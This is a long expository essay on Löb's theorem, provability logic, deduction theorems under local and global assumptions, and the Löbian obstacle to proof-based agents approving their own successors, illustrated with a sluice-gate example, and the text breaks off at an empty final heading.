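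For T, both necessitation and Löb's theorem are claims of admissibility. The deduction theorem needs a derivation that starts from the premise as an assumption, and neither claim supplies one. The discussion of M-Phi's post describes a closely related contrast using the older terms "rules of inference" and "rules of proof", which it traces to a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley.

A rule can be admissible even when the corresponding boxed implication fails. *Constructive Provability Logic* (2012) studies a version of provability logic that does not assume that every statement is true or false. The paper shows that Löb's rule holds there whether or not the accessibility relation is transitive, while the proof of Löb's axiom needs transitivity. Ordinary possible-world models can illustrate the difference. Let u be accessible from w and v from u, but not v from w, and let C be false at u and v. At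 u, □C is false, so □C → C is true. Since u is the only world accessible from w, □(□C → C) is true at w and □C is false, so Löb's axiom fails at w. The model is not a counterexample to Löb's rule, because the rule requires □C → C to hold at every world and it is false at v.

### Local and global premises

In *Modal Logics*, Fitting (1989) avoids the dispute by allowing both kinds of assumption in one system. An assumption is *local* if we suppose it is true at a particular world, and *global* if we suppose it is true at every world. "It is raining" is a natural local assumption, and □X → X, in the example about strengthening K, is a global one. In terms of provability, a local assumption is taken to be true, and a global assumption is taken to be a theorem.

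In a later version, which Hakli and Negri describe, a derivation has two parts. The first part may use axioms, global premises, modus ponens and necessitation. In the second part local premises may come in, but necessitation is no longer allowed. (Fitting's 1989 rule for axiomatic proofs puts local premises before any use of necessitation instead. This looks like a slip, since one could then write down a local premise X and infer □X on the next line.)

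There is a deduction theorem for each sort of premise:

- Y follows from the local premise X exactly when X → Y follows without it.
- Y follows from the global premise X exactly when Y follows from the local premises X, □X, □□X and so on.

The second statement contains an infinite list, but a derivation is finite and uses only part of the list. Alexander Chagrov and Michael Zakharyaschev give a version for K with a finite list. If a derivation of B from A applies necessitation m times to formulas that depend on A, then K proves that A, □A and so on, up to A with m boxes, together imply B. Hakli and Negri dislike this because the theorem no longer has its usual form and now varies from one modal logic to another. That is a real drawback, but the implication also shows how the derivation used its assumption.

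Even specialists can easily miss the distinction. Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda, who use the local version when they define consequence through models, thank a colleague for pointing out "this subtle distinction."

For global premises, some modal logics have a single pattern of implication that covers every case, and others do not. Gyenis, Molnár and Öztürk (2026) note in *More on modal logics and deduction* that K has no such pattern. K and all its axiomatic extensions have a weaker deduction theorem, in which the pattern may change from case to case. This is usually called the "local" deduction theorem, but the name is unrelated to Fitting's local premises. Krawczyk (2023) proved in *Deduction Theorem in Congruential Modal Logics* that, outside the normal logics, there are as many logics without even the weaker theorem as there are real numbers. Gyenis and colleagues construct equally many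 that have the full theorem, although the boxes of these logics do not distribute over "and" and no redefinition makes them do so.

### The correct version for GL

In GL, a single pattern is enough. Let "B follows globally from A" mean that B has a derivation from A in which necessitation may be applied to any line. Then:

B follows globally from A exactly when GL ⊢ (A ∧ □A) → B.

The infinite list reduces to A and □A because GL proves □A → □□A. This formula follows from Löb's axiom, though it is not itself an axiom in the formulation used here. Let D be A ∧ □A. If A and □D are both true, then □A is true, so D is true. GL therefore proves A → (□D → D). Necessitation and distribution give □A → □(□D → D), and Löb's axiom then gives □A → □D. Since □D implies □□A, we have □A → □□A.

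One direction of the equivalence is immediate. If GL proves (A ∧ □A) → B, we can assume A, infer □A by necessitation, and obtain B by propositional logic.

For the other direction, we go through a derivation from A line by line, as in the first-order proof, and show that GL proves D → Bᵢ for each line Bᵢ. Axioms and modus ponens work as before, and D → A is a tautology. The remaining case, which caused trouble before, is a line □Bⱼ obtained by necessitation from an earlier line Bⱼ. We already know that GL proves D → Bⱼ. Since this is a theorem that depends on no assumptions, we can apply necessitation and then distribution to get □D → □Bⱼ. D also implies □D, because D contains □A, □A implies □□A, and □A and □□A together are equivalent to □D. Hence GL proves D → □Bⱼ.

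*Modal Logic via Global Consequence* (Wen 2019) states the same equivalence for every axiomatic extension of K4, which is K with the axiom □A → □□A. Both parts of the condition A ∧ □A are needed. A follows globally from itself, but GL does not prove □A → A. □A follows globally from A, but GL does not prove A → □A.

A particular derivation may not need both the assumption and its boxed form. *(Non-)well-founded derivations in the provability logic GLP* (Shamkanov, 2025) gives a method for telling which it needs. GLP is a provability logic with infinitely many boxes, and its fragment with only the first box is GL. Shamkanov writes a derivation as a tree with the conclusion at the root. An assumption goes into the final implication with a box if its path to the root passes through necessitation, and without a box otherwise.

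We can now correct the formula in the puzzle. Let A be □C → C. Here is a derivation of C from A in GL, with necessitation unrestricted:

1. □C → C (assumption)
2. □(□C → C) (necessitation applied to line 1)
3. □(□C → C) → □C (Löb's axiom)
4. □C (lines 2 and 3)
5. C (lines 1 and 4)

The derivation uses the assumption twice. Line 5 uses it directly, and line 2 puts a box on it. So the implication that we may infer is

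((□C → C) ∧ □(□C → C)) → C.

We can also prove this without mentioning derivations from assumptions. By Löb's axiom, □(□C → C) implies □C. □C and □C → C together imply C.

The puzzle's formula, (□C → C) → C, leaves out the condition □(□C → C). This condition is false at w in the two-world model that refutes the formula at w. No world is accessible from u, so □C is true at u. C is false at u, so □C → C is false at u, and u is accessible from w.

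If C is ⊥, then □C → C is Con(T), and the corrected formula becomes

(Con(T) ∧ □Con(T)) → ⊥,

or equivalently Con(T) → ¬□Con(T): if T is consistent, then T does not prove that it is. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a sentence of arithmetic, and T proves it. Necessitation then gives the usual statement about T.

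## How should "if A is provable, then B is provable" be formalised?

Gödel's second theorem can be stated as a claim about T or as a sentence that T proves, Con(T) → ¬□Con(T). English often leaves it unclear which we mean. Critch's post *Löb's Lemma* explains necessitation roughly by saying that if we can prove A, then we can prove that we can prove it. It explains provability of provability, □A → □□A, in almost the same words and adds that this is "basically the same as the previous point". That is fair as an informal explanation, but necessitation is a rule that takes us from the theorem A to the theorem □A, while □A → □□A is itself a theorem. The English fits A → □A nearly as well, but that is false for some sentences A.

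The phrase "given A, we can prove B" is even more ambiguous. "Given A" may mean that A is true or that A has a proof. "We can prove B" may mean that B follows from A or that T has a proof of B. The whole phrase may state a fact about T or a theorem of T. The table lists five claims the phrase can express.

| Claim | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ B | If A is a theorem of T, then B is a theorem of T. |
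| T ⊢ □A → □B | T proves that if A has a proof in T, then B has a proof in T. |
| T ⊢ A → B (the same as T + A ⊢ B) | B follows in T from the assumption that A is true. |
| T ⊢ A → □B | T proves that if A is true, then B has a proof in T. |
| T ⊢ □A → B | T proves that if A has a proof in T, then B is true. |

We call the claim in the first row "the rule from A to B". Since □A is true exactly when T ⊢ A, and likewise for B, this rule holds exactly when the sentence □A → □B is *true*. The claim in the second row is that T *proves* this sentence.

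These differences matter only when A is a hypothesis that T may not prove. Mathematicians can usually ignore them because "we have A" normally means that A is a theorem. If T ⊢ A, each of the five claims leads to T ⊢ B. The rule gives this directly, A → B gives it by modus ponens, and □A → B gives it by necessitation and then modus ponens. The other two give T ⊢ □B. If T proves no false Σ1 sentences, then □B is true, because it is Σ1, and so T ⊢ B.

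### Löb's theorem in all five forms

The puzzle about 2 = 1 began with such a hypothesis, □C → C. Between them, Yudkowsky and his commenters wrote Löb's theorem in all five ways, with □C → C as A and C as B.

| Claim | When it holds |
|---|---|
| If T ⊢ □C → C, then T ⊢ C | always (Löb's theorem) |
| T ⊢ □(□C → C) → □C | always (Löb's axiom) |
| T ⊢ (□C → C) → C | only if T ⊢ □C ∨ C |
| T ⊢ (□C → C) → □C | only if T ⊢ □C |
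| T ⊢ □(□C → C) → C | only if T ⊢ C |

A commenter called Sasha derived the formula in the last row from Löb's axiom and the soundness of PA (the fact that PA proves only truths). The formula is true because if PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C, so C is true. But PA does not prove the formula for every C. In T, □(□C → C) is equivalent to □C. Löb's axiom gives one direction, and the other holds because C implies □C → C. The formula is therefore equivalent to the reflection statement □C → C, which T proves only if it proves C. We can use soundness, as Sasha does, when we reason about PA, but not within PA.

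Another commenter thought the puzzle moved from "if we can prove X, then we can prove Y" to "if X is true, then we can prove Y", and objected that X could be true but not provable. His objection is right about the formula in the fourth row. But the puzzle uses the formula in the third row, which concludes that C is true, not that C is provable.

### Which claims imply which

If T ⊢ A → B, then T ⊢ □A → □B. Necessitation gives T ⊢ □(A → B), and distribution then gives T ⊢ □A → □B. So whenever we derive B from A by ordinary reasoning in T, T also proves that if A is provable, then B is provable.

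T ⊢ □A → B also implies T ⊢ □A → □B. By necessitation and distribution, T proves □□A → □B, and T proves □A → □□A.

To get from T ⊢ □A → □B to the rule "if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ B", we need an assumption about T, and it is enough that T proves no false Σ1 sentence. Suppose that T ⊢ A. Then T ⊢ □A, so T ⊢ □B. Since □B is a Σ1 sentence, it is true, which means that T ⊢ B.

This assumption is necessary. Let T be the theory we get by adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA. As we saw, T is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. T therefore proves □B for every B, because a proof of a contradiction can be extended to a proof of anything. So T proves □A → □B for all A and B, even when A is 0 = 0, which T proves, and B is ⊥, which T does not prove. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* is to find a sentence whose reflection statement T refutes. One answer is ⊥, since T proves □⊥ and refutes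 ⊥.

The derivability conditions alone cannot replace the assumption, because the formula "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies all three (proving this is another exercise in the textbook). If the box had that meaning, T would prove □A → □B for every A and B, and we would learn nothing about which sentences T proves.

T ⊢ A → □B implies the rule from A to B under the same assumption about T, because T ⊢ A again gives T ⊢ □B. But it does not imply T ⊢ □A → □B. If A is □⊥ and B is ⊥, then A → □B is the tautology □⊥ → □⊥, while □A → □B is □□⊥ → □⊥, which T does not prove if it proves no false Σ1 sentence, as explained below.

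The relations are simpler when A is a Σ1 sentence, such as "this program presses the button". T then proves A → □A, so □A → B implies A → B, and □A → □B implies A → □B. If T proves no false Σ1 sentence, the five claims form a chain in which each implies the next:

□A → B, then A → B, then □A → □B, then A → □B, then the rule from A to B.

For other sentences A, T can prove □A → B without proving A → B. For example, if B is □A, then □A → B is a tautology, but A → B becomes A → □A, which T need not prove.

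### Why the converses fail

In the following examples, T proves no false Σ1 sentence.

To see that T ⊢ □A → □B does not imply T ⊢ A → B, let A be Con(T) and B be □Con(T). Then □A → □B is

□Con(T) → □□Con(T),

which is an instance of provability of provability. A → B is

Con(T) → □Con(T),

which means that if T is consistent, then T proves that it is. T also proves Con(T) → ¬□Con(T). If it proved both, it would prove that Con(T) is false, and therefore □⊥. But □⊥ is a Σ1 sentence, and it is false because T is consistent. So T does not prove A → B.

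Gödel's second theorem is an example. T proves □Con(T) → □⊥, which means "if T proves its own consistency, then T is inconsistent". Formalising the theorem without those two boxes gives Con(T) → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥, the claim that T is inconsistent.

This example is a special case of an exercise in the same textbook, which is to show that GL proves

□¬□C → □C.

In other words, if T proves that C has no proof, then C has a proof. This is the claim Jaress defended in his comment on the puzzle, stated inside T. The short proof of that claim works here too, with Löb's axiom in place of Löb's theorem. Without the outer boxes, the formula would be the puzzle's ¬□C → C.

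The rule from A to B can also hold when T does not prove □A → □B. Let A be □⊥ and B be ⊥. T does not prove □⊥, because □⊥ is a false Σ1 sentence. So "if T ⊢ □⊥, then T ⊢ ⊥" is true, simply because its condition is false. The corresponding formula is

□□⊥ → □⊥.

This is a reflection statement for □⊥. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T proves □⊥, which T does not.

T cannot prove □□⊥ → □⊥, although the formula is true. A proof in T would show that T is not one of the consistent theories that prove their own inconsistency. If we grant that PA proves only truths, we can conclude that PA is not such a theory, but PA cannot prove this about itself.

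Two further exercises in *The Unprovability of Consistency* concern the same gap. The first is to show, using the soundness of PA, that if PA ⊢ □A, then PA ⊢ A. The second is to explain why it does not follow from this rule that PA ⊢ □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that implication only if PA ⊢ A. The intermediate formula, □□A → □A, does not follow from the rule either. By the same theorem, PA proves it only if PA ⊢ □A.

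So even if a rule holds for T, we still have to show that T can prove the boxed version. Encyclopedia.com's *Provability Logic* describes this step for modus ponens, where the boxed version is distribution. T can also prove the boxed versions of necessitation and Löb's theorem, but not that of the rule from □A to A.

### What would be provable if A were an axiom?

"If A is provable, then B is provable" can also mean that B would become provable if we added A to the axioms. The box for T + A expresses this directly as □ₜ₊ₐB, where the subscript names the theory T + A. We can also express it with the ordinary box, because T proves the deduction theorem about itself:

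T ⊢ □ₜ₊ₐB ↔ □(A → B).

For the right-to-left direction, any proof of A → B in T is also a proof in T + A. Since A is an axiom of T + A, B follows by modus ponens.

We prove the left-to-right direction using the line-by-line conversion from the proof of the deduction theorem. A program can convert the code of a proof of B in T + A into the code of a proof of A → B in T, and T can prove by induction on the number of lines that the program always succeeds. A theory much weaker than PA is enough for this, with induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded ("for every x up to n") and an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. This theory also proves a single sentence stating the equivalence for all A and B.

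As an example, let B be ⊥. Then T + A is inconsistent exactly when T proves ¬A, and T proves this equivalence. If A is Con(T), then ¬A is equivalent to □⊥, so

T ⊢ Con(T + Con(T)) ↔ ¬□□⊥.

The formula □□⊥ → □⊥ is equivalent in T to Con(T) → Con(T + Con(T)), which means that if T is consistent, it remains consistent when we add Con(T) as an axiom. T does not prove this, by Gödel's second theorem applied to T + Con(T).

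Distribution shows that □(A → B) implies □A → □B, but the two sentences can have different truth values. Let T be PA, let A be Con(PA) and let B be ⊥. Then □A → □B is true because PA does not prove Con(PA). But □(A → B) is false, because it would mean that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent, and all the axioms of that theory are true. In general, □A → □B concerns only what T already proves. If T does not prove A, the conditional is true whatever B is, so its truth does not show that B would follow if we added A to T.

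The stronger claim, T ⊢ A → B, holds exactly when every theory that extends T and proves A also proves B. The forward direction follows by modus ponens. For the converse, T + A extends T and proves A, so by assumption it proves B, and the deduction theorem gives T ⊢ A → B.

Anand (2004), in *An arguable addition to the standard Deduction Theorems of first order theories*, overlooks this difference. He argues that T + A ⊢ B if and only if T ⊢ B "when we assume" that T ⊢ A. In the key step of his proof, he assumes that in *every* extension of T, B is provable whenever A is. Under that assumption his conclusion is correct, for the reason just given. But he then applies it to a case where he has the rule only for PA itself.

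Anand applies this to Gödel's sentence G. If PA proves G, then PA also proves ¬G. From this, he infers PA ⊢ G → ¬G, and therefore PA ⊢ ¬G. G has the form "for every x, R(x)", and PA proves R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on. PA would therefore prove every instance of G and also prove ¬G. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent ("omega-inconsistent"). Anand recognises that this conflicts with the standard account of Gödel's theorems and concludes that that account should not count as definitive.

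The mistake is in the inference to G → ¬G. PA + G extends PA and proves G, but it does not prove ¬G, because all its axioms, including G, are true. If PA proved G, necessitation would give PA ⊢ □G, which is equivalent in PA to ¬G. But the one-line proof of G in PA + G uses the new axiom, so it is not a proof of G in PA. The attempt to prove Löb's theorem under an assumption failed at step 8 for the same reason.

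Gödel's first incompleteness theorem also rules out any theorem like Anand's for the rule alone. Let A be any sentence that T does not prove. The rule from A to ⊥ then holds because T does not prove A. If this implied T ⊢ A → ⊥, T would refute A. So T would refute every sentence it does not prove, contrary to Gödel's theorem.

### Choosing the formula

Three questions are usually enough to choose the right formula for a claim about conditional provability.

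1. *Which theory contains the proof of B?* If the claim is about what would be provable after adding A as an axiom, write □(A → B). If it is about what T proves as it stands, use separate boxes or turnstiles for A and B.
2. *Does the claim suppose that A is true or that A is provable?* Write A for the first and □A for the second. Then ask the same about the conclusion, and write B or □B.
3. *Is the claim a theorem of T or a statement about T?* If T is supposed to prove it, T ⊢ goes in front of the whole formula, and the proof may not use the soundness of T. If we are making the claim from outside, we can use the soundness of T, provided that we believe it.

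Three similar remarks about PA have different formalisations. "If PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is" supposes that Con(PA) is true, so its formula is Con(PA) → ¬□Con(PA). "If PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent" supposes that Con(PA) is provable, so its formula is □Con(PA) → □⊥. PA proves both formulas, and they are equivalent. "If we added PA's consistency as an axiom, we would get a contradiction" is about a different theory, PA + Con(PA). Its formula is □(Con(PA) → ⊥), which is false.

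## When can Löb's theorem be used under an assumption?

To use Löb's theorem, we need T to prove □C → C. When we reason about agents, we often reach □C → C only after supposing something else, such as that a program will output 1. We would then like to conclude C under the same supposition:

if T + X ⊢ □C → C, then T + X ⊢ C.

This inference is invalid. Let T be PA, X be Con(PA) and C be ⊥. Con(PA) is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so PA + Con(PA) proves □⊥ → ⊥. But PA + Con(PA) does not prove ⊥, because all its axioms are true. The puzzle about 2 = 1 relied on the same inference, with □C → C as X.

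Visser and Zoethout (2018), in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*, state a version of Löb's theorem that helps to explain the failure. Let U be a theory with a modest amount of arithmetic whose theorems are all theorems of T. If U ⊢ □C → C, then U ⊢ C, even though the box refers to T rather than U. Step 8 of the ten-step proof fails in T + X but works in U, because T proves whatever U proves, and U can confirm by calculation that T proves it. So the theory we reason in may be weaker than the theory the box refers to, but not stronger.

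We can even assume every reflection statement at once, as long as we don't also assume that they are provable. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) describes a system that does this. Its "global" axioms are those of GL, its "local" axioms are all the formulas □A → A, and necessitation applies only to what follows from the global axioms. If we made the reflection statements global too, then for every A, necessitation would give □(□A → A), Löb's axiom would give □A, and reflection would give A.

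### Assumptions that imply their own provability

Löb's theorem does work under an assumption that begins with a box, and under a Σ1 assumption:

- If T ⊢ □X → (□C → C), then T ⊢ □X → C.
- If X is Σ1 and T ⊢ X → (□C → C), then T ⊢ X → C.

The two derivations run in parallel. Every formula in the table is a theorem of T.

| Step | Boxed assumption | Σ1 assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □X → (□C → C) | X → (□C → C) | hypothesis |
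| 2 | □□X → □(□C → C) | □X → □(□C → C) | necessitation and distribution |
| 3 | □□X → □C | □X → □C | Löb's axiom |
| 4 | □X → □□X | X → □X | provability of provability; X is Σ1 |
| 5 | □X → □C | X → □C | steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □X → C | X → C | steps 1 and 5 |

Only step 4 depends on the kind of assumption. If X is an arbitrary sentence, we still have the first three steps of the right-hand derivation, and steps 1 and 3 together give

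T ⊢ (X ∧ □X) → C.

So C follows if X is both true and provable. We can drop □X from the condition whenever T ⊢ X → □X. In the counterexample, PA does not prove Con(PA) → □Con(PA).

Similar rules appear in work on modal proof systems. In *Dual-Context Calculi for Modal Logic*, Kavvos (2016) restricts necessitation as Hakli and Negri do and proves a form of Löb's rule for a constructive version of GL. If A follows from □A and some assumptions in both boxed and unboxed form, then □A follows from the boxed assumptions alone. In *Reasoning in circles*, Iemhoff (2021) proves a variant for GL that concludes A instead of □A. Some of its assumptions may appear only with a box, and the others must appear in both forms.

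As an example of a boxed assumption, let C be ⊥. If T proved □X → Con(T), the rule would give T ⊢ □X → ⊥. T would then prove that X is unprovable, and hence that T is consistent, which is impossible because T is consistent. So T does not prove □X → Con(T) for any X. In particular, we cannot derive Con(T) in T even from the assumption that T proves Con(T).

Iemhoff mainly discusses *circular* proofs, which Daniyar Shamkanov introduced and which give another way to see why the box on the assumption matters. In a circular proof, a branch may end at a goal that already occurred lower down on the same branch. Suppose we want to derive □C from □(□C → C) in K4, which lacks Löb's axiom. By K4's rule for the box, it is enough to derive C, using □(□C → C) and its unboxed form, □C → C. By □C → C, it is enough to derive □C. We may still use □(□C → C), so we have returned to our original goal, which completes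 the circular proof. Shamkanov showed that the formulas with circular proofs in K4 are exactly the theorems of GL.

The puzzle's formula does not have such a proof. There we want to derive C from □C → C rather than from □(□C → C). It is again enough to derive □C, but K4's rule for the box discards any assumption not of the form □A, so we would have to derive C from no assumptions. This differs from the original goal, so the proof does not return to that goal as a circular proof must.

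### Assumptions about a program's output

A supposition about what a program will do is often a Σ1 sentence. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a deterministic agent as a function, agent(), that returns an integer encoding an action. Another function, world(), calls agent() and returns the payoff. The sentence X, "agent() returns 1", is Σ1, so T ⊢ X → □X. An agent that supposes X and derives □C → C may therefore conclude X → C.

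Suppositions about what a program will *not* do need more care. "agent() does not return 1" could be true because agent() runs forever, and no finite record would show this. But if T proves that agent() halts, the sentence is equivalent in T to "agent() returns something other than 1", which is Σ1. Löb's theorem can then be used under the supposition that agent() returns 1 or the supposition that it doesn't. It can't generally be used under the supposition that T is consistent, that is, that a search for a contradiction in T never succeeds.

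### An implication treated as one sentence

There is also a form of Löb's theorem that places no restriction on the assumption:

If T ⊢ □(A → B) → (A → B), then T ⊢ A → B.

This is Löb's theorem with A → B as C. Its hypothesis looks like T ⊢ A → (□B → B), which is not enough in general, but it is stronger. If we rearrange it, it becomes

T ⊢ A → (□(A → B) → B).

We now have to derive B from A and the assumption that A → B is provable. This assumption is weaker than □B, because any proof of B can be extended to a proof of A → B. In the counterexample, A = Con(PA) and B = ⊥, so the hypothesis would require PA to prove □□⊥ → □⊥, which it does not.

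Since □(A → B) is equivalent in T to the claim that T + A proves B, the hypothesis amounts to T + A ⊢ □ₜ₊ₐB → B. So we are applying Löb's theorem to T + A, with a box that means provability in T + A.

The rules for boxed and Σ1 assumptions are special cases. Suppose that T ⊢ A → □A and T ⊢ A → (□B → B). Then:

1. T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B) (distribution)
2. T ⊢ □(A → B) → (A → □B) (line 1 and A → □A)
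3. T ⊢ □(A → B) → (A → B) (line 2 and A → (□B → B))
4. T ⊢ A → B (Löb's theorem)

This form suits agents that act on implications. *Controlling Constant Programs* considers an agent that can output only 1 or 2. It might prove that the payoff is 1,000,000 if it outputs 1 and 1,000 if it outputs 2. The post calls these two implications together a "moral argument" for outputting 1. One of them is true only because its condition is false. The agent's choice depends on whether the whole implication A → B is provable, so T can sometimes prove from the program's text what would happen if □(A → B) were true. The Troll Bridge argument, about an agent deciding whether to cross a bridge, applies Löb's theorem in this way.

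### What if every assumption qualified?

Löb's theorem could be used under every assumption if T proved A → □A for every A. Visser and Zoethout show that T proves A → □A for every A if and only if it proves (□A → A) → A, the puzzle's formula, for every A.

For one direction, suppose □A → A. By the first principle, □(□A → A), so Löb's axiom gives □A, and A follows. For the other direction, suppose A and let D be A ∧ □A. Since □D implies □A and we have assumed A, we have □D → D. Applying the puzzle's formula to D gives D, which includes □A.

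PA and the other theories considered so far use classical logic, in which every sentence of the form "A or not A" is a theorem. If a classical theory T proves A → □A for every A, it also proves its own inconsistency. When A is Con(T), this principle and Gödel's second theorem together give ¬□⊥ → □⊥, so T proves □⊥. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) describes the classical system with this principle as "degenerate".

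Intuitionistic logic does not include "A or not A", so ¬□⊥ → □⊥ gives only ¬¬□⊥, not □⊥. Visser and Zoethout extend Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of PA, to a theory that proves A → □A for every sentence A, where □ means provability in the new theory. The new theory proves the same Σ1 sentences as Heyting arithmetic, so it does not prove □⊥. *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic* (2023) studies the corresponding modal logic. The calculus's rule for □ keeps assumptions that have no box, which K4's rule discards.

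### Löb's Lemma

Critch wrote *Löb's Lemma* to separate the part of Löb's proof that needs the hypothesis □C → C from the part that does not. The lemma is:

If T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → C), then T ⊢ □L ↔ □C.

L is the sentence from the ten-step proof. According to the lemma, L is provable exactly when C is, and T proves this without any assumption about C. (Critch writes Ψ for L and p for C.)

Critch proves □L → □C by assuming □L:

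1. T + □L ⊢ □□L (provability of provability)
2. T + □L ⊢ □(□L → C) (construction of L and distribution)
3. T + □L ⊢ □C (lines 1 and 2, by distribution)
4. T ⊢ □L → □C (deduction theorem)

The converse does not need an assumption. Because C → (□L → C) is a tautology, T ⊢ □C → □(□L → C). By the construction of L, T ⊢ □(□L → C) → □L, so T ⊢ □C → □L.

Löb's theorem now takes six lines. Suppose that T ⊢ □C → C, and use the diagonal lemma to choose L.

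1. T ⊢ □L → □C (Löb's Lemma)
2. T ⊢ □C → C (hypothesis)
3. T ⊢ □L → C (lines 1 and 2)
4. T ⊢ L (line 3 and the construction of L)
5. T ⊢ □L (necessitation)
6. T ⊢ C (lines 3 and 5)

If □C → C is provable only in T + X, this proof fails at line 5, just as the ten-step proof failed at step 8.

The half of the lemma that this proof doesn't use tells us what is missing. Since □L and □C are equivalent in T, we can replace □L with □C in the construction of L, which gives

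T ⊢ L ↔ (□C → C).

So L is equivalent in T to the reflection statement for C, even though L is defined self-referentially. If X is □C → C, then line 4 just restates the assumption. Line 5 would require □X, which means that the assumption is provable.

### Is the deduction theorem safe here?

When a reader questioned his use of the deduction theorem, Critch also explained why his proof uses it correctly. The deduction theorem is a fact about PA and propositional logic, and it applies as long as we derive the conclusion from an assumption X and existing theorems by propositional reasoning alone. His proof of the lemma meets this condition because □L → □□L and the instances of distribution are theorems of PA, so they remain available under any assumption. The statement that defines L is also a theorem, and the proof applies necessitation to it before assuming □L.

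He added a warning to the post that X ⊢ A, his notation for PA + X ⊢ A, does not imply X ⊢ □A. His counterexample takes both X and A to be Con(PA), written as ¬□(1 = 0).

The lemma would still hold if its proof applied necessitation to a line that depends on an assumption, because the only assumption is □L, which is boxed. Kavvos proves as a corollary that, in any of his logics that prove □A → □□A, if A follows from boxed assumptions, then □A follows from the same assumptions.

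Another reader pointed out that the proof does not need the deduction theorem. It seemed to him that Critch had moved □L to the left of the turnstile only to move it back. We can instead write each line as an implication in T, as in steps 3 to 6 of the ten-step proof. Critch agreed, but said he found it more intuitive to assume something and later drop the assumption, and that doing so saved parentheses.

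Heck (2012), in *The Derivability Conditions, Again*, had already derived □L → □C without the deduction theorem, and credited Albert Visser with observing that it holds for any C. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) calls the derivation of Löb's axiom from this implication "known and standard". Heck also noticed that the implication can be used to prove Gödel's second theorem without Löb's theorem. If C is ⊥, then L is Gödel's sentence and the implication is □L → □⊥, the main step in the proof of the second theorem given earlier.

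## Why can an agent not prove that a successor using its own proof system is right?

Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when an agent that acts on proofs considers building another such agent. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action achieves its goal, G. It can write a new agent or rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) whether such an agent can approve a successor very similar to itself, which could then approve another, and so on. They called these "tiling" agents because the design repeats. In the most straightforward version, the agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

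### What the parent has to prove

Call the first agent the parent. Let a be the sentence "the parent builds the successor". For each action open to the successor, let b be the sentence "the successor exists and does this". Both agents follow the same rule:

- The parent builds the successor only if it has found a proof in T of a → G.
- The successor does b only if it has found a proof in T of b → G.

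The parent can read the successor's program. The program does b only after checking a proof of b → G, so for every b,

T ⊢ b → □(b → G).

The successor exists only if the parent builds it, so b implies a. To prove a → G, the parent must therefore be able to prove b → G for every b. This would be easy if T also proved the reflection statement

□(b → G) → (b → G).

Suppose b. Then b → G is provable, so b → G is true, so G.

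We use the same argument when we judge the parent. We expect it to act well because it acts only on proofs in T and we believe that T proves only truths. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, wanted an agent to be able to justify its successor by the argument its designers used to justify the agent. But by Löb's theorem, T proves the reflection statement for b → G only if it already proves b → G. So the parent learns nothing about b from knowing that the successor checks its proofs.

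The parent could instead prove b → G separately for each action, but it would then have to think of every action in advance, and a successor is useful largely because it can find actions that the parent has missed. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, concerns reliable reasoning about future versions of an agent that may be far more intelligent than the current one. For such a successor, the parent needs a single theorem that covers all actions.

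An agent still faces the problem if it leaves its program unchanged. In the 2014 paper, deciding not to self-modify is an action like any other. Its effect is that the same program makes the next decision, and the agent has to justify that too.

### An example with three actions

Suppose the successor will control a sluice gate above a village, and G is "the village stays dry tonight". The successor can keep the gate closed (b₁), open it halfway (b₂) or open it fully (b₃). An outside adviser sends it one message with a recommended action and a purported proof in T that the action achieves G. If the proof is valid, the successor follows the recommendation. Otherwise it keeps the gate closed.

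The axioms of T describe the dam but do not determine what the adviser will send. T proves b₁ → G and b₂ → G. It also proves that if the gate is fully open, the village stays dry if and only if an old embankment holds, but the axioms do not determine whether the embankment will hold.

It follows that T does not prove b₃ → G. If it did, the adviser could send that proof. T would then prove that if the successor exists and receives this message, the embankment holds. But neither the successor's existence nor the content of the message affects the embankment's strength.

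| Action | What T proves from the program | Does T prove that the action achieves G? |
|---|---|---|
| b₁, keep the gate closed | the successor does this if it receives no valid proof | yes |
| b₂, open it halfway | b₂ → □(b₂ → G) | yes, from the description of the dam |
| b₃, open it fully | b₃ → □(b₃ → G) | no |

The parent cannot complete the last row. To get from b₃ → □(b₃ → G) to b₃ → G, it needs the reflection statement □(b₃ → G) → (b₃ → G). T does not prove b₃ → G, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove the reflection statement either. T proves that the reflection statement is equivalent to b₃ → G, so one is as hard to prove as the other. If b₃ → G is false, then b₃ is true, so b₃ → G is provable but false, and the reflection statement fails.

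Yet the successor is safe. T does not prove b₃ → G, so no message can contain a valid proof of it, and the successor will never open the gate fully. We can conclude this from outside T, but to conclude it within T, the parent would have to prove ¬□(b₃ → G). That statement implies Con(T), which T cannot prove if it is consistent, so the parent rejects the successor because it cannot rule out that the gate will be fully opened.

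If we remove b₃ from the successor's options, the parent can approve the successor at once, because T proves G in both remaining cases. Perhaps only a naive strategy needs the reflection statement, which would be an objection to the whole line of research. Engineers already verify complicated programs by reasoning about what those programs do, and a self-modifying agent could accept only successors that it can verify in this way.

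The reply is that the first agent in a long chain cannot work out in detail what the millionth will do. It might argue that every agent in the chain builds only agents it has proved safe, but this argument infers "safe" from "proved safe" at every link. The disagreement is largely about whether useful successors will be simple enough to verify directly. The example can't settle this because we chose its three actions ourselves.

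Fallenstein and Soares give a version with expected utilities, in which the agent has a fallback action and takes another action only if T proves that it is at least as good. An untrusted program called the suggester supplies the proofs, as the adviser does in our example. To justify a successor of the same design, the agent needs the reflection statement for every claim of the form "this action is at least as good as the successor's fallback". By Löb's theorem, T would then have to prove all these claims, and so prove that the successor's fallback is the worst of all possible policies.

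### Finished proofs and proofs not yet found

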